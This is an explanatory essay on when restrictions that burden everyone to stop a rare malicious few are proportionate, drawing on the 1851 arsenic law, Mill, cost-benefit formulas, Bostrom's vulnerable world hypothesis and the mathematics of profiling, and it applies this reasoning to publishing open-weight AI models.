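# Restrictions on everyone aimed at a dangerous few: when they are proportionate, and the case of open-weight AI models

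## What is a restriction on everyone aimed at a few?

A general restriction is a rule that limits or burdens everyone because a few people would misuse the freedom it limits. Airport searches and background checks on gun buyers are familiar examples. Nearly everyone who goes through them means no harm, but they exist because of a malicious minority, a small group whose members the authorities cannot identify in advance and whose misuse may kill people or do other lasting damage. Governments have long argued over such rules, and recently the argument has spread to artificial intelligence, where some developers publish capable models for anyone to download. The sale of arsenic in Victorian Britain, an older and simpler case, illustrates most of the issues.

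### Arsenic and the Act of 1851

Until 1851, anyone in Britain could buy or sell arsenic. Peter Bartrip's *A "Pennurth of Arsenic for Rat Poison"* (1992) describes its many uses. Farmers dipped sheep in it, using four pounds per hundred animals, and steeped seed grain in it. Households used it to kill rats and mice. Doctors prescribed it for fevers, migraine and especially skin disease, taxidermists preserved specimens with it, and manufacturers coloured wallpaper, curtains, candles and children's toys with it. Some country druggists estimated that they sold more than a ton a year. In a magazine article of the time, a little girl asks a village grocer for two ounces of it along with her family's tea and flour.

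Arsenic also suited a poisoner. It has no colour, smell or taste, dissolves in water, and kills in small doses. It is hard to establish how often people used it for murder. Official returns show that 239 people in the United Kingdom stood trial for murder or attempted murder by any poison between 1839 and 1849, about 22 a year. Coroners in England and Wales separately reported 540 deaths by poisoning in 1837 and 1838, 185 of them from arsenic. Campaigners for a law regularly quoted the coroners' figures, although these included accidents and suicides as well as murders.

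Bartrip advises scepticism about all these numbers, because a poisoning could pass for an illness and the chemical tests were unreliable. But he endorses the view of two other historians, Anne Crowther and Brenda White, that suicide by poison was rare, murder by poison was rarer still, and accidents at home and at work were the main danger. This is an informed judgement rather than a count. If it is right, accidental poisoning killed more people than murder by poison, although campaigners for regulation dwelt on "secret poisoning".

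Parliament responded to the campaign with the *Sale of Arsenic Regulation Act 1851*. Its preamble gives a single reason for the law, that unrestricted sale "facilitates the Commission of Crime". Before handing over arsenic in an ordinary retail sale, the seller had to write down in a book the date, the quantity, the buyer's name, address and occupation, and the intended use. Both the seller and the buyer had to sign the entry. If the seller did not know the buyer, the sale also needed a witness who knew them both, and the witness had to sign too. The Act banned sales to anyone under full age.

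The seller also had to colour each pound of arsenic with at least an ounce of soot or half an ounce of indigo. Buyers could get it uncoloured if the colouring would spoil it for a non-agricultural use, but only in lots of ten pounds or more. Anyone who sold arsenic outside these rules, gave the seller false particulars or vouched for a stranger could be fined up to £20. The Act did not cover medicines on a doctor's prescription or wholesale orders. A farm labourer who wanted a few pounds to steep wheat now had to account for himself in writing, although only about two dozen people a year stood trial for poisoning in the whole country.

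The Earl of Carlisle, the minister in charge of the bill, conceded in the Lords debate (Hansard, *HL Deb 13 March 1851 vol 114 cc1300-1*) that the law could not keep poison from people who knew of other substances, but he thought it could keep arsenic from the ignorant. He was in effect predicting that better-informed poisoners would show what criminologists now call displacement, an offender's switch to another source, tool or target.

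### The clause on women

The bill nearly barred all women from buying arsenic. Hansard's *HL Deb 24 March 1851 vol 115 cc422-4* shows Carlisle proposing that shops should sell it to "none but male adults", because fatal accidents had followed when people sent young children and female servants to buy it. The Lords agreed. Six weeks later the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote to the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, to protest at this "gross insult to every woman in the country". In the letter, printed as Mill's own in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XIV*, he pointed out that men outnumbered women in the criminal records by four to one. Parliament had been alarmed by two or three recent poisonings by women. Mill wrote that if the last few murderers had had red hair, Parliament might as well have barred red-haired men from owning deadly weapons.

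Mill thought the clause was aimed at murder, but Carlisle had defended it as a guard against accidents. Mill's objection still largely holds, because two other measures addressed accidents. The age limit already dealt with children. Carlisle also proposed, in the same speech, colouring arsenic so that nobody would mistake it for flour, and this made a mix-up less likely whoever bought it.

Mill also wrote in the letter that restrictions on both men and women would have treated all mankind as children and given up part of what was valuable in English freedom, but would still have given "an equal measure of justice to all". He thought a burden on everyone was a lesser wrong than a burden on a class defined by a trait that had no real bearing on guilt.

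The final text omits the clause and refers only to a "Person of full Age". Bartrip attributes the change to women's protests. He also says the Commons passed the bill exactly as the Lords had sent it, but that is hard to reconcile with Mill's letter, which was still attacking the clause in May, when the bill was already in the Commons. It is unclear whether the letter contributed to the change.

### Mill on poisons and beer houses

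Mill returned to poisons eight years later, in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where he worked out something close to a general position. He held that government may take precautions against a crime before anyone commits it, but that the power to prevent is much easier to abuse than the power to punish, because an official could describe almost any legitimate freedom as making some offence easier. Mill added that the description would often be fair. That makes the problem harder, because if almost every freedom really does help some criminal, showing that a particular freedom does so cannot be enough to justify restricting it.

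Mill argued that a ban on making and selling poison would be right if murder were its only use. But people also want poison for innocent and useful purposes, and any restriction on murderers would restrict them too. He thought such restrictions infringed the buyer's liberty rather than the seller's, and he assessed each possible measure by asking how it would affect an honest buyer.

Mill readily accepted a compulsory warning label, since a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the thing is poisonous. He rejected requiring a medical certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison sometimes impossible and always expensive to get for legitimate uses. He may well have had a recent bill in mind. In June 1857, The Spectator's *Sale of Poisons* reported on a proposal to require every buyer to produce a certificate from a doctor, a clergyman or a magistrate. Mill did accept a register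 of sales, with a witness where there was no prescription. He called this "preappointed evidence", Jeremy Bentham's phrase for formalities completed beforehand so that there is proof if a dispute arises, such as the signatures on a contract. Honest buyers would hardly notice the register, but it would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

Most of what Mill described was already law under the Act of 1851, and he was less harsh about it here than in his letter to Grey, where he had attributed even a restriction that applied equally to everyone to timidity. His case for the register depends on somebody suspecting poison and then proving it, and the standard chemical test for arsenic could still give contradictory results when inexperienced people used it. The register also does little to stop a person who expects to be caught and does not care.

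Alcohol was a harder case for Mill. *On Liberty* accepts that only people of known good character should sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, that the law may set opening hours, and that landlords should lose their licence if their house causes disorder. But Mill rejected any limit on the number of beer houses that was meant to make drink harder to get. He objected that such a limit inconvenienced everyone because some would abuse the easier access, and that it treated working people as children. The second objection is to paternalism, the attempt to protect drinkers from themselves, and it does not apply to a rule on poisons, which protects other people. The first objection, that many people are restricted because of the misconduct of a few, applies to every general restriction.

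Mill was willing to go further in restricting people who had already shown themselves dangerous. He thought a person once convicted of violence while drunk could rightly be placed under a special restriction "personal to himself" and penalised merely for being found drunk again. The conviction provided some evidence about the individual, which the clause on women had lacked.

### When the problem arises

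A general restriction is worth discussing only if four conditions hold. First, many people use the thing innocently, since otherwise a ban would do little harm. Second, few people intend harm, since otherwise the rule would be an ordinary restriction on offenders. Third, nobody can tell the two groups apart when it matters. The poisoner and the householder both asked for arsenic "to kill rats". Fourth, punishment afterwards cannot repair the harm, and the threat of hanging deters only people who believe they will be hanged. Money can make up for most careless damage to property, so a court can leave people free and order the wrongdoer to pay, but it cannot do that for the victim of a poisoning.

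These conditions are matters of degree. A druggist in a small town knew most customers by sight and so had some idea of whom to refuse, far more than a druggist in London had. The witness rule in the 1851 Act was meant to give druggists similar knowledge about buyers they didn't know.

### The main forms, and what each costs

Restrictions on everyone can differ greatly in how much they burden people. In Bartrip's account of the arsenic debate, most of the types of restriction had supporters.

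| Form | In the arsenic debate | Cost to an innocent person |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | William Farr, the statistician of the General Register Office, proposed in 1841 to end the supply of arsenic for killing vermin | Loss of the use, or the price of a substitute |
| Licence | A doctors' petition of 1849 asked for the licensing of every retailer; Farr wanted industrial users to hold an employer's certificate | Fees and paperwork, fewer shops, exclusion of those who cannot qualify |
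| Record-keeping | The seller's book, with signatures | A few minutes and some privacy |
| Screening | The question about purpose, and the witness who knew both parties | Intrusion, and refusal for some honest people |
| Delay | No fixed waiting period in the Act, though a stranger had to go and find a witness | Time, which matters most when the need is urgent |
| Redesign | Soot or indigo in the powder | A product that works less well for some purposes |

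In 1849 the Pharmaceutical Society sent 1,600 questionnaires to its members. Among those who answered the question, supporters of a ban on retail sale outnumbered opponents two to one, though these chemists did not need to dip sheep themselves. The Society's committee nevertheless concluded that a total ban was inconsistent with legitimate trade.

Licences burden some people more than others. Mill observed of taxes on drink that every increase in cost amounts to a prohibition for those who cannot afford the higher price, and the same is true of a certificate that a labourer must pay a doctor to sign. Licences also create a group that gains from the rule. Bartrip argues that the medical and pharmaceutical professions "hijacked" the arsenic question, partly to shut unqualified competitors out of their trades. Their proposals could still have been right, but their interest in the outcome is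 a reason to examine those proposals closely. Sellers were eventually licensed. The London Gazette (1909) printed the form on which a trader applied to sell certain poisonous substances, and the applicant still had to promise to obey the Act of 1851.

Record-keeping seems to burden buyers the least, at least at the time of purchase. The later burden depends on what happens to the records and whether a buyer has reason to fear someone reading them. Screening is a minor inconvenience for most people but a serious burden for a few, since a newcomer with nobody to vouch for him can't buy the product at all.

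Unlike the others, redesign can work without anyone judging the buyer. It was also the only part of the 1851 procedure likely to save a child who found the packet in a cupboard. But a craftsman who needed a few ounces of plain arsenic now had to buy ten pounds or do without. According to Hansard, Carlisle himself had warned earlier that month that buyers forced to take more than they wanted would leave the surplus lying about.

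### The proportionality test

Judges in many countries now assess restrictions of this sort using the four questions of the proportionality test. The UK Supreme Court set them out in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), a case about a Treasury order restricting an Iranian bank's access to Britain's financial markets because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. Under the majority's version, which UK Human Rights Blog (2013) reproduces, judges ask whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, and whether the result strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) traces the approach to a Canadian judgment of 1986, *R v Oakes*. The Victorian arsenic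 register predates the test but illustrates how the four questions work.

The first step is easy here, because preventing murder is as serious an aim as a law can have. The stated aim still matters, because a law against accidental poisoning would have had more rules about labels and storage and fewer about signatures.

The second step is to check whether a register helps at all. It plausibly could, because a poisoner who must sign for arsenic before a witness leaves a trail and may think better of it. But the Act's record is discouraging. Bartrip reports that the toxicologist Alfred Taylor credited it in 1857 with "some good", while believing that sellers often broke it, and some years later called it "a dead letter". Grocers went on selling uncoloured arsenic to anyone who asked. Others thought that poisoners had switched to other substances. Without enforcement, a register burdens honest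 shopkeepers and their customers with paperwork and does very little to deter offenders.

The third step is to find the least restrictive means, the measure that achieves the aim with the smallest burden on those affected. Labelling is milder than a register, but it would not stop a murderer, who already knows what is in the packet. Leaving precautions to the trade would also have been milder, and almost all of the 761 chemists who told the Pharmaceutical Society that they sold arsenic claimed to take precautions already. But a voluntary rule would not have constrained the sellers who took none. Lord Reed, in the minority in *Bank Mellat*, worded this step more carefully than the majority, asking whether a less intrusive measure was available "without unacceptably compromising" the objective. On that wording, a government must adopt a milder alternative only if the loss of protection is tolerable,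 and much of the dispute about any general restriction is over how much loss is tolerable. The proposed clause on women would probably have failed this step, since colouring the powder met Carlisle's worry about accidents without excluding anybody.

A measure may pass the first three steps and still impose too great a burden, so the fourth step weighs the burden against the benefit. For the register, the burden was a few minutes, a signature and the disclosure of one's business to a grocer, repeated over a very large number of purchases. The benefit was whatever poisonings it prevented. Mill thought the balance acceptable because the burden was so slight, and in theory he was surely right, but if Taylor's later verdict is correct, the benefit was slight as well. Part of this step is to calculate the break-even burden, which is the average burden per person above which the rule does more harm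 than it prevents. The rest is a question of fairness, which the calculation does not settle. Courts have had to consider both parts when a measure covers a whole population.

### Open-weight and closed AI models

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access through its own service, where it can keep records, refuse requests and shut off accounts.

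The arsenic problem reappears when a developer considers publishing the weights of a capable model. Researchers, companies and hobbyists would use them for ordinary work, but a very small number of people might use them to break into computer systems or to get help with a biological weapon. The developer cannot tell from a download who intends harm, and a later prosecution would not undo a serious attack. A rule against publication would restrict all of these people. Milder restrictions are also harder to apply than they were at a shop counter, because a downloaded model, unlike a packet of arsenic, can be copied and shared without limit. A register would name only the first person to take a copy.

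## Can such a restriction be rational when offenders are very rare?

The rarity of offenders is not enough to condemn a restriction on everyone, as the short calculation below shows. In the 1840s, fewer than one in a million people in the United Kingdom stood trial for poisoning each year. A critic of the arsenic register could have said that no sensible government burdens millions of people because of a handful, and people now say much the same about airport searches and limits on publishing AI models.

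### The break-even burden

Let m be the share of the population who would attempt an attack in a given year, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. Let e be the share of successful attacks that the restriction prevents, after allowing for attackers who switch to another method. Let H be the harm from one successful attack, in money. Putting a price on deaths is contentious, but the calculation works in any unit as long as harm and burden are measured in the same one.

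In a population of N people, N × m attempts take place each year and N × m × p of them succeed. The restriction prevents N × m × p × e successes and so avoids harm worth N × m × p × e × H. If it costs each person b a year on average, the total cost is N × b. The two totals are equal when

b = m × p × e × H

This is the break-even burden. N cancels, so it is the same for a large country as for a small one. The large country has more people to inconvenience but also more attackers.

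Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10 million attempts an attack each year, that 1% of attempts succeed, and that the restriction prevents half of the successes. If one success does 10 million dollars' worth of harm, the break-even burden is half a cent per person a year, and almost any rule that people notice imposes a greater burden than that. If one success does 10 trillion dollars' worth of harm, the break-even burden is 5,000 dollars per person a year, and even an expensive and irritating rule could be worth having. Offenders are equally rare in both cases, so their rarity alone doesn't determine whether a restriction is rational.

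The figures in the second case don't match the real world, though. In a world of 8 billion people, they imply 800 attempts and eight successes every year, with each success costing 10 trillion dollars. Anyone who uses a vast harm in the formula therefore has to use a much smaller m or p than for an ordinary crime. If only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, the world can expect such a disaster about once every 125 years, and the break-even burden falls from 5,000 dollars to 5.

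Population size no longer cancels out if the number of attackers is fixed. Suppose 20 foreign agents will target a country however many people live there. The total benefit of the restriction is then the same in a large country as in a small one, so a country with ten times the population can justify only a tenth of the burden per person. If the harm from each attack also grows with the population, as it would in an epidemic, the two effects offset each other. When one country acts alone against a worldwide danger, its own people carry the whole burden, much of the benefit goes to foreigners, and attackers who live elsewhere are unaffected.

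### How far uncertain inputs move the answer

The formula multiplies its inputs, so errors in them multiply too. The first row below repeats the invented example, and each other row changes one or more inputs.

| m | p | e | Break-even burden if H is 10 million dollars | Break-even burden if H is 10 trillion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 50% | 0.5 cents | 5,000 dollars |
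| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 50% | 0.05 cents | 500 dollars |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 50% | 0.0005 cents | 5 dollars |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 5% | 0.05 cents | 500 dollars |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 5% | 0.0005 cents | 5 dollars |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 100% | 1 dollar | 1 million dollars |

In the last two rows, m and p are each ten times lower or higher than in the first. Errors of that size are common in estimates for a rare kind of attack. With H at 10 trillion dollars, the break-even burden ranges from 5 dollars to a sum that hardly anyone earns in a year.

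The value of e deserves as much attention as the others but gets less in public argument. The Earl of Carlisle expected the arsenic law to stop ignorant poisoners but not informed ones. For such a law, e is high if ignorant people carry out most of the successful attacks and low if skilled people do. It could be negative if the law hampered defenders more than attackers.

### When many people hold the means

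The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, approached the problem from the number of people who have the means of catastrophe. He wanted to estimate how long technological civilisations last, partly to explain why astronomers have found no others. In his model, every actor has the same small chance of setting off the catastrophe in any given year, the actors decide independently, and the first event ends the story. If there are A actors and each has a yearly chance q, the chance of getting through y years is (1 − q)^(A × y). The expected wait is then very nearly

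1 ÷ (A × q)

and the median wait, by which the chance of catastrophe has reached one half, is about 0.7 ÷ (A × q).

Suppose each actor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of offending each year. With 1,000 actors, the expected wait for the first offence is 100 years. With 1 million actors, it is about five weeks, even though the average actor is no more dangerous.

Partial measures also do little when the number of actors is large. A rule that took the means away from half of the million would lengthen the expected wait for a catastrophe from five weeks to ten. Restoring a wait of a century would require excluding 99.9% of them. So a restriction can easily pass the break-even test, because each catastrophe it delays or prevents would do so much harm, and still give a society only a few more weeks.

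Sotos roughly estimated the number of actors by counting the people who had written five or more scientific articles indexed under "genetic techniques" between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses that figure, assumes each person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, and calculates a median survival time of 3.8 years.

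That result is hard to believe. If 180,000 people had posed such a risk since 2015, the chance of reaching late 2026 without a catastrophe would have been about one in seven. Our survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a catastrophe, but very few lesser attacks have been recorded either. More likely, far fewer than 180,000 people could cause a catastrophe. Sotos says that the number actually engineering organisms is "certainly far smaller". He models only people who could both make and deliver a weapon, and he assumes that the weapon never fails.

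The model is more useful for showing how the danger changes as a technology spreads. If the number of actors grows by 1% a year, a median wait of 600 years shrinks to about 190. Sotos stresses defence as the remedy. A vaccine that makes a weapon harmless removes the weapon's holders from the count of actors without restricting them, although someone still has to develop, manufacture and distribute it in time.

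### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers what governments could do if millions of people did acquire such means. He begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where it needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

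Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but in a large population a few people would, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, and some of them would go ahead whatever the penalty. Bostrom calls the people who would destroy even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable in this way. In a world of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people. If each of them destroyed a city, civilisation would not survive.

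Bostrom then considers milder responses. Governments could try to keep the discovery secret, but other scientists would make it again. They could confiscate the materials, but glass and metal are everywhere. Threats of punishment do not work on people who accept their own destruction. Governments could also persuade or treat potential attackers, but Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many attackers a new technology would need to cause devastation, and if one is enough, it makes little difference whether there are 8,000 or 4,000.

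Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world acquires far stronger powers of preventive policing and global governance than it has now. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

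A technology can create the problem even if it is harder to use than the imaginary bomb. Bostrom compares two weapons that each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is one small nuclear device, most cities would probably escape. If it is a germ that can kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. In the break-even formula, a larger H makes up for a smaller m and p.

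Bostrom considers general surveillance as a response to dangers of this kind. In his illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if the cost fell to about 140 dollars per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output.

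### Objections to the argument for surveillance

That price covers running the system but not the effects of living under it. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people guarded and conventional. He says he has largely left these drawbacks aside because they are well known, and he does not judge whether the system would be worth having. He concludes only that the possibility of a vulnerable world is one more reason in favour of stronger policing. The paper is therefore hard to refute, but it does not by itself justify a surveillance programme.

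The danger grows because Bostrom thinks the system may have to be built before the threat appears. A blogger might publish an easy recipe for mass destruction next week, and nobody could build a reliable system in a few days. So he considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He quotes a warning by Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, that compulsory cameras might operate lawfully for years and still be hard to dismantle, and far too powerful if the wrong people gained control of them. Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent bodies to consent before anyone used the system, and that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a crisis. Both are possible, but he offers little evidence for either.

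The formula can include this objection, because a risk of tyranny is part of the burden. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that worldwide surveillance created a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a lasting tyranny, which people would consider as bad as losing 1,000 trillion dollars. The expected loss would be 1 trillion dollars a year, or 125 dollars for each of 8 billion people, nearly as much as the equipment costs. A calculation that includes small chances of disaster on only one side will favour whichever policy prevents them.

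The economist Robin Hanson disputes the premise. In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he notes that many people in technology believe small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poisons, germs and computers, but says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules designed around extreme and unlikely events may work badly the rest of the time. His first point counts strongly against the claim that the world is already becoming vulnerable, but less against Bostrom, who worries about a discovery that has not happened yet and might give no warning in the statistics. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects instead that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a claim about m, and there is some evidence on it.

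### What the record shows about attempts and successes

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the best-known case of a private group that sought weapons of mass destruction. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Bostrom cites Aum and al-Qaeda as groups that tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. So m is not zero, and some people who attempt mass killing have money and organisation. But Aum's earlier attempts with biological agents had failed, which suggests that p was low even for a group with far more resources than most.

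Deadly attacks with biological weapons more broadly have also been rare. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 risk assessment that listed 24 crimes with biological agents between 1990 and 2015 and another 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014. The crimes caused one death. Only one of the terrorist incidents killed anyone, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people. Many of the incidents were hoaxes or threats. Other estimates put the frequency of such events at 0.35 to 3.5 a year.

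About two incidents were recorded each year, and the world had about 6 billion people for much of that time, so m is about one in 3 billion. That is 300 times lower than the figure in the invented example and 3,000 times lower than Bostrom's one in a million. As for p, none of the 66 incidents killed more than five people. Even if all of them had been serious and similar attempts at mass murder, 66 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Many were not such attempts, so they are even weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

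One can also put the recorded deaths into the formula. At an assumed 10 million dollars a life, six deaths over about four decades come to 1.5 million dollars a year, or a fortieth of a cent for each person alive. A restriction that prevented all six would have failed the test if it had cost the average person one cent a year. This leaves out the cost of cleaning buildings and of public fear, but no plausible allowance for these would bring the figure near 5,000 dollars. The case for a heavy restriction therefore depends on the risk of attacks much worse than any in this record.

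The datasets differ in what they count as an attempt. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* uses a database that includes planned violence and threats but leaves out criminal acts with no ideological motive. *Terrorist Attacks Against COVID-19-Related Targets during the Pandemic Year 2020* uses the Global Terrorism Database, a large collection drawn from media reports, and says that it includes failed attacks but not plots, so the attackers must have been "out the door". *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* uses the same database but says that it excludes failed incidents. This is probably a mistake or loose wording, since the same study classifies incidents by whether they succeeded.

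These differences affect p. Counting every threat as an attempt gives a very low success rate, while leaving out failures gives a very high one. No public dataset can include people who tried and gave up without telling anyone.

A deeper problem with using the past to estimate m is that the record shows how many people attempted an attack while attacks were hard, whereas Bostrom's one in a million refers to people who would act if it were easy. Much of the gap between the two figures may be opportunistic attackers, who have few resources and would attempt harm only if the means were easy to get. If so, a technology that made attacks easier would raise both m and p. Whether AI models make attacks easier is a separate question with its own evidence.

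### Neglect of probability

People are also bad at using small probabilities even when they know them. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people attend to how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing 20 dollars. The median answer rose sensibly, from 1 dollar for a 1% chance to 18 dollars for a 99% chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, it rose only from 7 dollars to 10 dollars.

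In his own experiment, Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was one in a million for some students and one in 100,000 for others. Some read a plain description, and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. The tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment from about 71 to 194 dollars with the plain description, and from about 133 to 241 dollars with the gruesome one, a smaller proportional increase. That difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that emotion plays a part. It is better evidence that people respond too little to probability, since across both descriptions a risk ten times as large only about doubled what the students would pay.

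The tendency to neglect probability bears on general restrictions because people vividly picture harms such as murder by a stranger. The Victorian campaigners who emphasized "secret poisoning" rather than accidents may have been relying on this tendency. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), Sunstein argues that terrorists also exploit it and that the law often responds to the resulting fear. Comparing what airport security has cost with what it has prevented partly tests that claim.

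People can just as easily make the opposite mistake and dismiss a risk because its probability is small. In a study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of death was 0.00000025 per trip. One person may reasonably ignore a risk of one in 500,000, but a government responsible for 200 million people who all face that risk should expect 400 of them to suffer the harm. Anyone who objects that attackers are too rare to matter makes this mistake if they consider only the rarity and not the size of the harm.

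### Should tiny chances of vast harm decide the matter?

The formula justifies any burden if H is large enough, however small m and p are. An official who wants a restriction need only describe a worse catastrophe, because nobody can prove that its probability is zero.

Averaging uncertain estimates makes this worse. Suppose three experts estimate the break-even burden at 5 dollars, 5,000 dollars and 1 million dollars, the range in the table, and a minister trusts them equally. The average is about 335,000 dollars, and nearly all of it comes from the highest estimate, so the most alarmed expert has in effect decided the matter alone.

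Ignoring every probability below some threshold would avoid this, but a danger just below the threshold would then count for nothing, and officials could exclude a large danger from consideration by dividing it into enough small ones. For cases where nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein mentions the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. But maximin gives no clear guidance if the worst outcome of doing nothing is a plague and the worst outcome of surveillance is a permanent tyranny.

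It seems better to give a small probability its full weight when there is some evidence for its size, and very little weight when the only argument is that nobody can rule it out. Decision-makers can apply this by running the formula backwards. They usually know the burden of a measure better than they know the risk, so they can work out how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the measure to break even. The required number of successful attacks a year is

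N × b ÷ (e × H)

and when this is well below one, it is roughly the chance of an attack in any given year.

A worldwide measure that costs a dollar per person a year would cost 8 billion people 8 billion dollars. If it would prevent half of all attacks, and each attack would do 10 trillion dollars of harm, it breaks even when the yearly chance of an attack is 0.16%, or about one in 600. Bostrom's surveillance system, at 140 dollars per person, would need a yearly chance of about 11% even if it stopped every attack. Including the invented allowance for tyranny raises that to about 21%.

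Informed people could reasonably disagree about whether one in 600 is too high. But nothing in the record since 1972 comes close to supporting 11%, so the case for a measure that costly has to depend on a forecast that mass killing will become much easier, or on a harm far greater than 10 trillion dollars.

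## Why not restrict only the dangerous people?

Restricting only the people who mean harm would spare everyone else, but when such people are rare, even a test for identifying them that sounds very accurate performs badly.

### Accurate tests and rare offenders

Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 100 million are planning an attack. The base rate, the share of a population that belongs to the group being looked for, is then one in 100,000. The police screen everyone with a test that catches 99% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. It flags 990 offenders and about 1 million innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 1,000 is an offender.

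The test has still narrowed the search to 1% of the population. Whether that is useful depends on what happens to the people it flags. A chance of one in 1,000 might justify a quick look at someone's file, but hardly a night in a cell or a ban on flying. If the police spend 1,000 dollars investigating each flagged person, the total cost is about 1 billion dollars, or roughly 1 million dollars for each offender on the list.

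Catching the last ten offenders would barely change these figures, because the problem is the false alarms. For half of the flagged people to be offenders, the test would have to flag only about one innocent person in 100,000. Repeated testing could achieve this if the tests were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated. A second test would then leave about 980 offenders and 10,000 innocent people, and a third would leave 970 offenders and 100 innocent people. In practice, the errors tend to repeat. A student whose nationality and travels put him on one list will probably match the next list for the same reasons. It is also hard to see how anyone could establish that a test catches 99% of attackers when there have been so few attackers to try it on.

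### Why checking people in proportion to risk wastes effort

A milder idea is to check everyone sometimes and riskier people more often. William Press, a computer scientist, examined how much more often in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009). He imagined one offender in a population of N people. Each person i has a probability p of being the offender, and the screeners know these probabilities exactly. For each check, they pick person i with probability q. They keep no list of people they have already cleared, so they may check the same person again, as airport staff may search the same traveller on every trip.

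In a population of N people with one offender, let p be the probability that a given person is the offender and q the probability that any one check selects that person. If that person is the offender, screeners need 1 ÷ q checks on average to reach them, so the overall average is the sum of p ÷ q across the population. When screeners choose at random, q is 1 ÷ N for everybody and the sum is N. When they choose in proportion to risk, q equals p, so each person contributes 1 and the sum is again N. Choosing in proportion to risk therefore finds the offender no faster, on average, than choosing at random.

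The sum is smallest when q, how often screeners check a person, is proportional to the square root of p, the probability that the person is a terrorist. Scientific American's *Math against Profiling* gives the example that if one person is nine times as likely as another to be a terrorist, screeners should check that person only three times as often.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 travellers, one is an offender, and 100 are each nine times as likely as any of the other 900 to be him. The offender is therefore equally likely to be among the 100 or the 900. The table shows the average number of checks before screeners reach him.

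| How screeners choose | Offender among the 100 | Offender among the 900 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |

Checking people in proportion to their estimated risk finds an offender quickly if he fits the profile but very slowly if he does not, because half of all checks go to the same 100 people, at least 99 of whom are innocent. The square-root rule rechecks the same people less often, and wrong risk estimates slow it down less. If the 100 are in fact no more dangerous than anyone else, the square-root rule needs 1,120 checks on average to find the offender, while checking in proportion to the supposed risk needs 1,640.

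The result depends heavily on the missing list. Press compares his rule with what an "omnipotent authoritarian" could do by ranking the whole population and checking each person once, starting with the most suspicious. In the example this takes about 300 checks. Press also measures success by the number of checks needed to find an offender who stays in the population until he is checked, but a hijacker may pass through the airport only once. If staff can search 100 travellers that day, they have a 10% chance of stopping him by searching at random and a 50% chance by searching the whole high-risk group. So Scientific American goes too far in concluding that ethnic profiling is no more effective than random checks, which is true in Press's setting but not in every setting.

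However, the model holds the risks fixed, whereas a group planning an attack can respond to a profile by sending someone who does not fit it. Press's assumption that the probabilities are known perfectly also favours profiling. ASIS, an association of security professionals, pointed out in *Traditional Profiling Ineffective, Study Says* (2009) that the study did not separate behavioural factors from racial or ethnic ones. The mathematics is the same for both, but behaviour may reveal a great deal about a person's intentions, and it is doubtful that ethnicity ever does.

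### The German search for sleepers

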